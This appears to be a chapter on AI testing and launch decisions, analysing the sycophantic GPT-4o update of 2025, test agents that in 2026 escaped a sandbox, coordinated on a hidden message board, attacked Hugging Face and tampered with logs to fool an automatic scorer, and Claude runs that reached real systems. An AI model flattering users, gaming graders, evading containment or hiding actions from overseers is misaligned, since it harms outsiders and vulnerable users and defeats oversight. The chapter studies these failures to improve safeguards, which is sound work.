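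Shortening a test matters most when each run is slow. If an agent needs an hour for each task and the team can run 20 tasks at once, it can complete 480 runs a day. In one week, the team completes 3,360 runs and has a 29% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault. In 60 days, it completes 28,800 runs and has a 94% chance. If each run took a second, the team could do the longer test in under half an hour, and OpenAI would have a good point about automation. But an automatic grader also has to recognise failures, and if it misses half of them, the upper bound on the fault rate doubles.

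The 3/*n* rule applies only when there are no failures. With one failure in 1,000 runs, the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.47%. Under deadline pressure, a team may be tempted to call that failure a fluke and run the test again. A system that fails 0.2% of the time has only a 14% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, but the chance of at least one clean result in five attempts is about 52%. If the team repairs the system instead, it should restart the count because the repaired system is a new version.

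Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Uber's prototypes had driven far less than that before the Tempe crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would need other methods.

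In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong, Jesse Mu and colleagues used small tests of a language model to forecast rare behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. An ordinary test marks each prompt as passed or failed, so a prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost always pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each prompt's probability of producing a dangerous answer. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise predictably as the set grows, which let them forecast those probabilities for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the one they had tested.

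This could be very useful to a team with only a few days, but like the estimate for Challenger's seals at 31°F, it extends a trend beyond the data. It also works only for behaviour that someone has thought to measure.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent, but in practice they rarely are. A team may reach 1,000 runs by trying 50 prompts 20 times each. If a model handles a prompt well once, it will probably do so again, so repetitions add less information than new prompts would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repetitions per prompt and *r* measures how similar their results are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). With 20 repetitions and an *r* of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 3%. The correction is approximate,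 and a team that has seen no failures has to guess *r*.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. If Ribas was right that long conversations confused Bing's chatbot, testing a million short ones would not have revealed the problem. The test resembles malicious use even less, because malicious users don't choose prompts at random. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that works, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

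Some of the tests that OpenAI is accused of rushing look for what a model can do with good prompting or fine-tuning, such as whether it can help make a biological weapon. A failure rate is the wrong measure for these tests, because one convincing success may be enough to answer the question. Testers need time mainly to find the right method, and there is no formula for how many days that will take. The best available guide is how long testers took to find such capabilities in earlier models, so the dates of the GPT-4 findings would be worth publishing.

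A staged rollout partly solves the mismatch between tests and use, because real users make odd requests that testers don't think of, such as comparing a chatbot to a robot named Sofia. This is the strongest argument for trials like Microsoft's. But such a trial exposes real people to the system from the start, so the project lead should get the review done and tell the users beforehand, and someone with the power to stop the trial should read their complaints while it runs.

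## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the main warning had come from expert testers who felt it was slightly off. OpenAI explained its decision in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

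### How the update was built

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated the result. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and the model becomes more likely to give the kind that score highly. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves.

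The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memories of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

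Separate tests could miss this. Suppose training favours a candid answer over a flattering one by ten points, and each of three changes cuts that lead by four. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by six points. With all three, the flattering answer leads by two, so training now pushes the model towards flattery.

The same reward can also encourage more dangerous answers. Someone who is furious with a relative, or who has decided to stop taking a medicine, may give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes their side. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

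OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that staff had traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Three months after the update, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

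Outside research makes this kind of side effect plausible. Oxford researchers trained five models to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The warmer models were 60% more likely to give a wrong answer, according to The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*. The researchers trained the models on example answers rather than thumbs-up data, so their study doesn't confirm OpenAI's particular explanation.

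### The evidence before launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although avoiding sycophancy was part of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had safety evaluations that could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Someone seeking approval for a bad plan is not malicious, so those tests were unlikely to catch the problem.

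OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and the one known internally as HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return each day.

This result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn them, so the model could have done well by being more flattering rather than more helpful. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and their colleagues later found the same problem in experiments with 2,405 people. Participants preferred sycophantic models, even though a single interaction with one made them up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, according to The Decoder's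 *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

Before a launch, OpenAI's experts also talk to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the April update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if this discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault, and OpenAI's post-mortem makes their warning sound vaguer than it was.

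### Numbers against unease

OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The original decision had some basis. Experts raise false alarms, and a small team's taste shouldn't automatically outweigh users' preferences. If the testers disliked every change of tone, their dislike of this one would be weak evidence of a problem.

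The weight a vague warning deserves depends on the testers' record. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%. A good A/B result should barely lower that figure if the suspected fault is something users enjoy. OpenAI already had a working version in ChatGPT, so a 31% chance would easily have justified a few days' delay.

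OpenAI could have used those days to test the suspicion. Its staff could have written 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan, then sent them to the old and new versions. If the old version endorsed 20 of the plans and the new one endorsed 50, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Managers would then have had a measure of the testers' concern to consider alongside their other numbers. OpenAI could also have kept the A/B test running and asked the people in it to describe the model's personality after a week.

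OpenAI asked whether the objection was strong enough to stop the release, as NASA had on the night before the Challenger launch. It could instead have asked whether the good results ruled out the objectors' concern, which they did not.

OpenAI's post-mortem does not name a deadline as a cause, and the New York Times investigation doesn't describe one. The pressure may have come from how the product team measured success. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the team, whose head, Nick Turley, was overseeing the update. Georgetown Law points out that the Financial Times had reported two weeks earlier on cuts to OpenAI's safety testing, but this does not show that OpenAI rushed this update. A project lead with plenty of time could make the same mistake if the launch decision depends on a figure that pleases executives.

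It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, and Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what threshold it had to meet.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI released and withdrew the update within a week:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night |
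| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published the post-mortem |

Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. When another claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, according to Georgetown Law, "I’m proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some users were deliberately provoking the model, so these examples don't show how often it gave such answers.

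Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that everyone was using an older version by late Tuesday. That was quick for a service with about 500 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Temporarily changing the instructions was also sensible, because it reduced the harm while engineers prepared the slower rollback.

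However, the version that OpenAI restored, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. In March, he and other executives had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced" responses, which was probably true compared with HH. A project lead who relies on rollback should check that the earlier version is acceptable in its own right, not just better than the one that failed.

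A system can also become harder to roll back as people grow attached to it. OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o in August 2025, but users objected so strongly that it restored access for paying subscribers. It retired the model in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' judgements or indirect measurements even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

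OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests, at least for its next major model. Its safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), gives sycophancy scores from offline tests of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. If it used similar scoring in the tests, the improvement may look larger than it is, for the same reason that thumbs-up ratings were poor evidence in April.

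Some independent researchers have also found improvements in later models. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs.

OpenAI also broadened what it measures. In October 2025 it introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which it describes in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By the following May it was checking live experiments for harmful answers about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The A/B test of April 2025 had no such check. But the safety sections of the 2026 report do not give a sycophancy score, so outsiders cannot use them to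 follow the trend from GPT-5.

It is harder to tell whether a bad result now stops a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant even though it did significantly worse than its predecessor on difficult prompts about gore and sexual content. The share of acceptable answers fell from 87% to 70% for gore and from 86% to 81% for sexual content. OpenAI added a safeguard against graphic sexual content for everyone, but for gore it described extra protection only for users it believed might be under 18. The launch did not break the promise, because these results concern prohibited content rather than personality, but it shows that a measured decline doesn't necessarily block a release.

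In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The promise about testers' judgements would be harder to keep if the metrics were good and only the testers objected. OpenAI has not described such a case in these safety reports. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

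### Learning from live use

In the same post-mortem, OpenAI argues that tests will never catch everything and that real use reveals subtle problems, such as changes in tone. The April episode partly supports this, because within days the public recognised a fault that the company's metrics had not shown. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and flattery that seems pleasant at first may become irritating when repeated.

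This is a good argument for a staged rollout, provided that the team exposes few people at first, measures the harm it is worried about, and can withdraw the system quickly. OpenAI's A/B test exposed few people but did not measure that harm. OpenAI then extended the update to everyone in two days, so most of what it learned came from full exposure. The rollback worked technically, with the reservation about GG.

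The first two conditions can conflict when the harm is rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000, about seven people would show such signs anyway. An update that raised the number by half would add three or four, too few to distinguish from chance. Among 500 million users, the same increase would affect 175,000 people. A team therefore has to look for rare harms directly, by reading conversations or simulating vulnerable users, instead of waiting for an average to change. It can also try a new model on past conversations before anyone uses it. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes a version of this, in which OpenAI estimates how often a model will produce prohibited content in conversations resembling real traffic.

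Even a perfect rollback restores only the software. Someone who stopped taking a medicine on Saturday because of an approving reply from ChatGPT may still be ill after the old version returns on Tuesday, and may not know that OpenAI has withdrawn the model that wrote it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases extend well beyond the April update, and they are not proof that the chatbot caused each crisis. But they are serious enough that OpenAI could not assume every mistake was reversible.

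The argument for learning from live use is weakest when a single failure can kill. If Uber had tested fewer cars, it would have endangered fewer pedestrians, but withdrawing the software the next day could not have helped Elaine Herzberg. A project lead with such a system needs a safeguard that works before anyone is hurt, and evidence that it works which was gathered without testing on the public.

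## Warning signs in OpenAI's agent tests, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least three times in the six weeks before the attack began, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents doing things they were not allowed to do. Each time, someone decided the tests could continue or resume.

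OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products to see how far the models could get, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The other, which did most of the work, was a research model that only a few employees used.

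OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The dates below come mainly from two press accounts of it, CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, and OpenAI disallowed internet access |
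| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | An internal file service that the agents were using failed | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
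| 19 and 20 July | A tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and found that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its role publicly |

### Late May: an internal team sees the agents online

The first known sign came on 8 May, when a model in training received a spreadsheet task it could not complete because the task depended on files stored online and the model had no internet access. OpenAI said it had not meant to create such a task. The model tried to get the files through an internal file service and failed, but it left a file of its own there. Within days, other agents were using the service to exchange requests and information, and OpenAI later called this their message board.

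An internal team saw an agent using the message board in May and also saw agents going online without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI banned the access, but agents kept finding ways onto the internet through May and June, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI apparently treated the problem as fixed without checking that the ban worked. The press accounts do not identify the team, where it recorded what it saw, or whom it told.

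A simple rule would have stopped the tests at this point. After any unauthorised internet connection, the run would stay off until someone outside the team had tried to repeat the connection and been unable to. OpenAI would probably have failed that check, since the agents were still getting online in June.

Another sign went unnoticed for months. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed Hugging Face's network as early as 13 May. He said OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by catching this activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, though researchers told Reuters the probing went further than OpenAI's report described. The researchers found no evidence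 that the probing led to a breach.

It would be unfair to blame the on-call staff in June for ignoring something they probably did not know about. But OpenAI had known since 26 May that its agents had been online, which was a good reason to find out where they had gone.

### 27 June: the decision not to stop

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders correctly traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff then decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

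The people on call decided they did not need to stop the test, so they presumably had the authority to do so. Their reasons are not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. It is also unclear whether the people on call knew what the internal team had seen in May, or whether they told the researchers running the test.

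The 30-minute stop rule that OpenAI adopted after the breach might have changed the outcome, depending on its wording. CyberScoop says the rule alerts staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the work if the issue remains unresolved. Under that wording, the on-call staff could have considered the June alert resolved because they knew its cause. Help Net Security says only a false alert avoids a pause. The June alert was true, so that version would have required a pause. A team writing a stop rule should state that explaining an alert is not enough to cancel the pause.

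IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends deciding in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes a security incident. Its list includes unauthorised access and attempts to bypass controls. If an agent did anything on the list, the company would isolate it and investigate before restoring its access. With such a list, the on-call staff would have had to decide only whether the agents had done one of these things, without also judging how serious it was, which is much harder during a shift.

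### Early July: a repair and a restart

On 4 July, the agents overloaded the file service and it failed. OpenAI investigated and found that the agents had compromised the service. It took the service offline, revoked credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

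Engadget reports that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. This seems to conflict with Axios's report that OpenAI cleared the message board during the repair. The engineers may have known more than their leaders, or rebuilding the service may simply have erased the messages. Either way, the internal team in May and the responders in June had seen something that the leaders handling the outage needed to know. The dispute over Challenger's seals had also stopped one level below the people in charge of the launch.

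The repair closed the route the agents had been using but did not change how they behaved. Within two days they had created a new message board in a completely different way. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for working around missing or broken tools, which may have strengthened the habit. AECL made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it repaired a switch and assumed this had fixed the cause of the overdose.

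The test also gave the agents a reason to look for another way out. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, it had 989 tasks, including 198 that none of the models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The experts who built the test had suspected that a few tasks were impossible. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or allowed the agents to give up. It could also have made restarting conditional on the agents not communicating with each other, and run a small group under close watch for a few days. Because the new board appeared so quickly, this trial might well have exposed it.

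OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later counted about 1,200 agents on the new board, about 700 of which joined the attack. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It learned the truth only after an alert on 19 July that agents were intruding on its own systems. By then, those agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

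### Whether the signs were clear at the time

OpenAI concluded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios, Forlini, and Metz and Stone all quote this wording, but IANS has "should have", which would mean that OpenAI was admitting a mistake and not only that it had an opportunity to respond earlier.

The on-call staff could reasonably argue that the signals looked minor in June, though none of these accounts quotes OpenAI as saying so. They were supervising a test in which agents were supposed to hack things, so an alert about suspicious activity was unsurprising. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate and does not regard communication as a problem in itself, though these agents were supposed to be isolated. Nobody had reported any harm outside the company. ITPro's account gives this argument some support, because even after the July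 outage OpenAI did not understand the full scale of what it was seeing.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once you know that it happened. Anyone reading the table above knows where its handful of warnings led, but the on-call staff saw one alert, perhaps among many that turned out not to matter. Outsiders could judge the decision more fairly if OpenAI published how many similar alerts its staff handled in June. Dismissing one would be hard to excuse if they received only one a month, but if they received fifty a day, more of the blame would belong to whoever designed the monitoring.

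Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by IANS, called OpenAI's response "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's security team knew that agents were exploiting one particular service, and he argues that it should have added enough monitoring to detect the next attempt. He said this after the breach, so hindsight may have made his language harsher, but his argument is based mostly on what OpenAI knew beforehand.

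One way to guard against hindsight bias is to compare the harm from stopping with the risk as it appeared on 27 June. Stopping makes sense if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that continuing leads to a serious breach that stopping would prevent, *L* is the harm from the breach and *C* is the harm from stopping. The July repair interrupted evaluations for three days, which gives a rough idea of *C*. If a serious breach would do 100 times as much harm as a three-day stop, the staff should have stopped the test unless they thought *p* was below 1%. It is hard to see how they could have been that confident about agents that were already moving through the network without permission.

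The best objection is that a stop might not have helped. OpenAI stopped its evaluations on 4 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face anyway. A stop on 27 June could have ended the same way, with OpenAI repairing the file service and quickly restarting, in which case *p* would have been small. This weakens the claim that the on-call staff could have prevented the breach. It also means a stop rule needs a restart condition. In this case, OpenAI needed to know why the agents were communicating and whether they still could before restarting.

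The decision on 27 June still looks wrong given the information OpenAI had, although the individuals on call may have had only part of it. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then a service had failed, and OpenAI had evidence that its agents had compromised it, as well as two earlier internal observations. People may have been slower to connect these facts if they had grown used to agents misbehaving in a hacking test. That would be normalisation of deviance, but there is no direct evidence of it.

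### Whether a deadline influenced the choice

None of the press accounts shows that a deadline influenced the decision on 27 June or the restart in July. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, so it had no public launch date to meet. OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, but that release doesn't show what the on-call staff were thinking. They may have wanted to avoid losing results or interrupting colleagues, or they may have thought the alert was unimportant.

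The independent investigation doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Almost everything publicly known about the June decision therefore comes from OpenAI. Messages and shift logs from 27 June would be much better evidence. Some may become public, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

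### What Anthropic found in its old records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

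*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) misleadingly says that the models "broke out" of their environment. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, and a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) makes the same point. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Claude mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

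Using the records, Anthropic found within two days what everyone had missed for up to three months. The records also included the models' written reasoning, which showed differences that a list of network connections would not have shown. In the four runs that affected the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued, while an unreleased research model reached the same conclusion about a different target and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, but the difference is specific enough to test.

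Stored records are useful only if someone searches them. Reading a small sample would probably have missed these cases. If Anthropic had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. It would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Anthropic found the six because it knew what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 had already put harmful software on the public internet, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped it notice the problem sooner. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that the review was encouraging but the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning.

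Records can also be unreliable if the system under test can change them. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions. The agents were trying to convince the test's automatic scorer that they had solved its tasks legitimately, and seemed to make less effort to hide their actions from people. Whatever the motive, a later investigator would have unreliable logs, so a team should store its logs where the system cannot reach them.

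Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, when it had found only transcripts in which Claude might have gone online. OpenAI had stronger evidence on 27 June and continued testing. The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because the Hugging Face breach had just shown everyone what could happen. Still, Anthropic's decision shows that a company can stop testing on suspicion and confirm the details afterwards.

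### When an internal test is a live test

By 26 May, OpenAI's agents could reach outsiders' systems, which made its test a live one. Anthropic was running a live test in April, and neither company had decided to run one. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and nobody had made a go/no-go decision about exposing it to the agents.

Other developers had the same problem. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. After incidents at four large developers in one year, a project lead should not assume that a test will stay inside the company just because it was planned as an internal test.

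An internal test can be riskier for outsiders than a public release, because the team has often removed safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had a good reason to do this, since they wanted to measure what the models could do without them. But OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal settings could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, according to CyberScoop. If the reduction is exactly 100-fold, removing those settings for a test leaves outsiders no worse off only when the sandbox contains at least 99% of the resulting dangerous behaviour. After 26 May, OpenAI did not have good grounds for assuming that its sandbox would do this.

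The two companies needed different precautions. An engineer could have found Anthropic's open connection in a few minutes by trying to load a public website from the test machine. The same check might not have helped OpenAI, because its agents found a route nobody knew was open. OpenAI needed someone to watch the agents during the run, with the authority and a clear instruction to stop them.

To decide how to treat an internal test, the project lead can ask what the system could reach if the sandbox failed. If it could reach the internet, the test needs a stop rule before the first run, and a named person has to accept the remaining risk. The delivery robot's yard test would need the same precautions if the gate to the street might be open. The lead should also check whether the machines are connected to anything other teams depend on, since OpenAI's agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure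 as well as Hugging Face's.

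## Decisions to delay or withhold models, 2025–2026

OpenAI held systems back in July 2025, August 2026 and September 2026, and Anthropic announced several measures together on 30 November 2026. A "delay" can be anything from a postponed launch to a halt in training, so readers need to know what the company stopped and what it continued. Almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, whose announcements mostly use "we" without naming the person who decided.

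### A model that OpenAI could not take back

On 12 July 2025, Sam Altman postponed a model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week. He wrote that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that it did not yet know how long this would take. It was the second postponement that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*.

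The model was open-weight, so anyone would be able to download its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run it on their own computer. Altman was concerned that a company cannot recall weights once it has released them. By contrast, OpenAI had begun withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after finishing the rollout. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot watch for misuse or stop people from training the safeguards away.

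This makes testing before release much more valuable. Suppose a fault does the same harm each day the model is in use. If the company withdraws the model after four days, it does four days of harm. If people use downloaded copies for two years, it does 730 days of harm, about 180 times as much. The same chance of catching the fault beforehand would therefore justify about 180 times the cost of delay. The real ratio would be smaller if users soon moved to newer models, but a test too expensive for an ordinary launch may still be worth doing for this one.

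OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. The delay mainly affected developers waiting for the model and did not apply to GPT-5, which OpenAI would run on its own servers. Altman gave a good reason for waiting, but his post did not specify an acceptance criterion or a test result that would have prevented the release altogether.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The restrictions on Astra in August 2026 had a written criterion. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

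On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical abilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI therefore restricted the work before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous, whereas Thiokol's engineers lost the argument over launching Challenger once they had to prove that the seals would fail. A project lead can make doubt enough to restrict work by writing down in advance what happens if a test is inconclusive.

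*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further tests that removed most of the doubt. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen them in training. OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

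After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Certain larger reinforcement-learning runs meant for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

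Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra would be available soon, because it judged the safeguards strong enough. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. The threshold therefore made the release of a more dangerous model conditional on stronger protection. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

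The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI simulated the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a separate test using prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone who made eight independent attempts on Astra would have a 51% chance of at least one success. Refusals alone could not justify the release, and OpenAI has other systems that look for misuse.

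OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That is a sensible reason to update a policy, but a company that changes its criteria while a model is waiting for approval can adjust them to fit the model, even unintentionally. OpenAI could address this concern by publishing the model's results under both versions.

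### Why a more capable agent can be less ready

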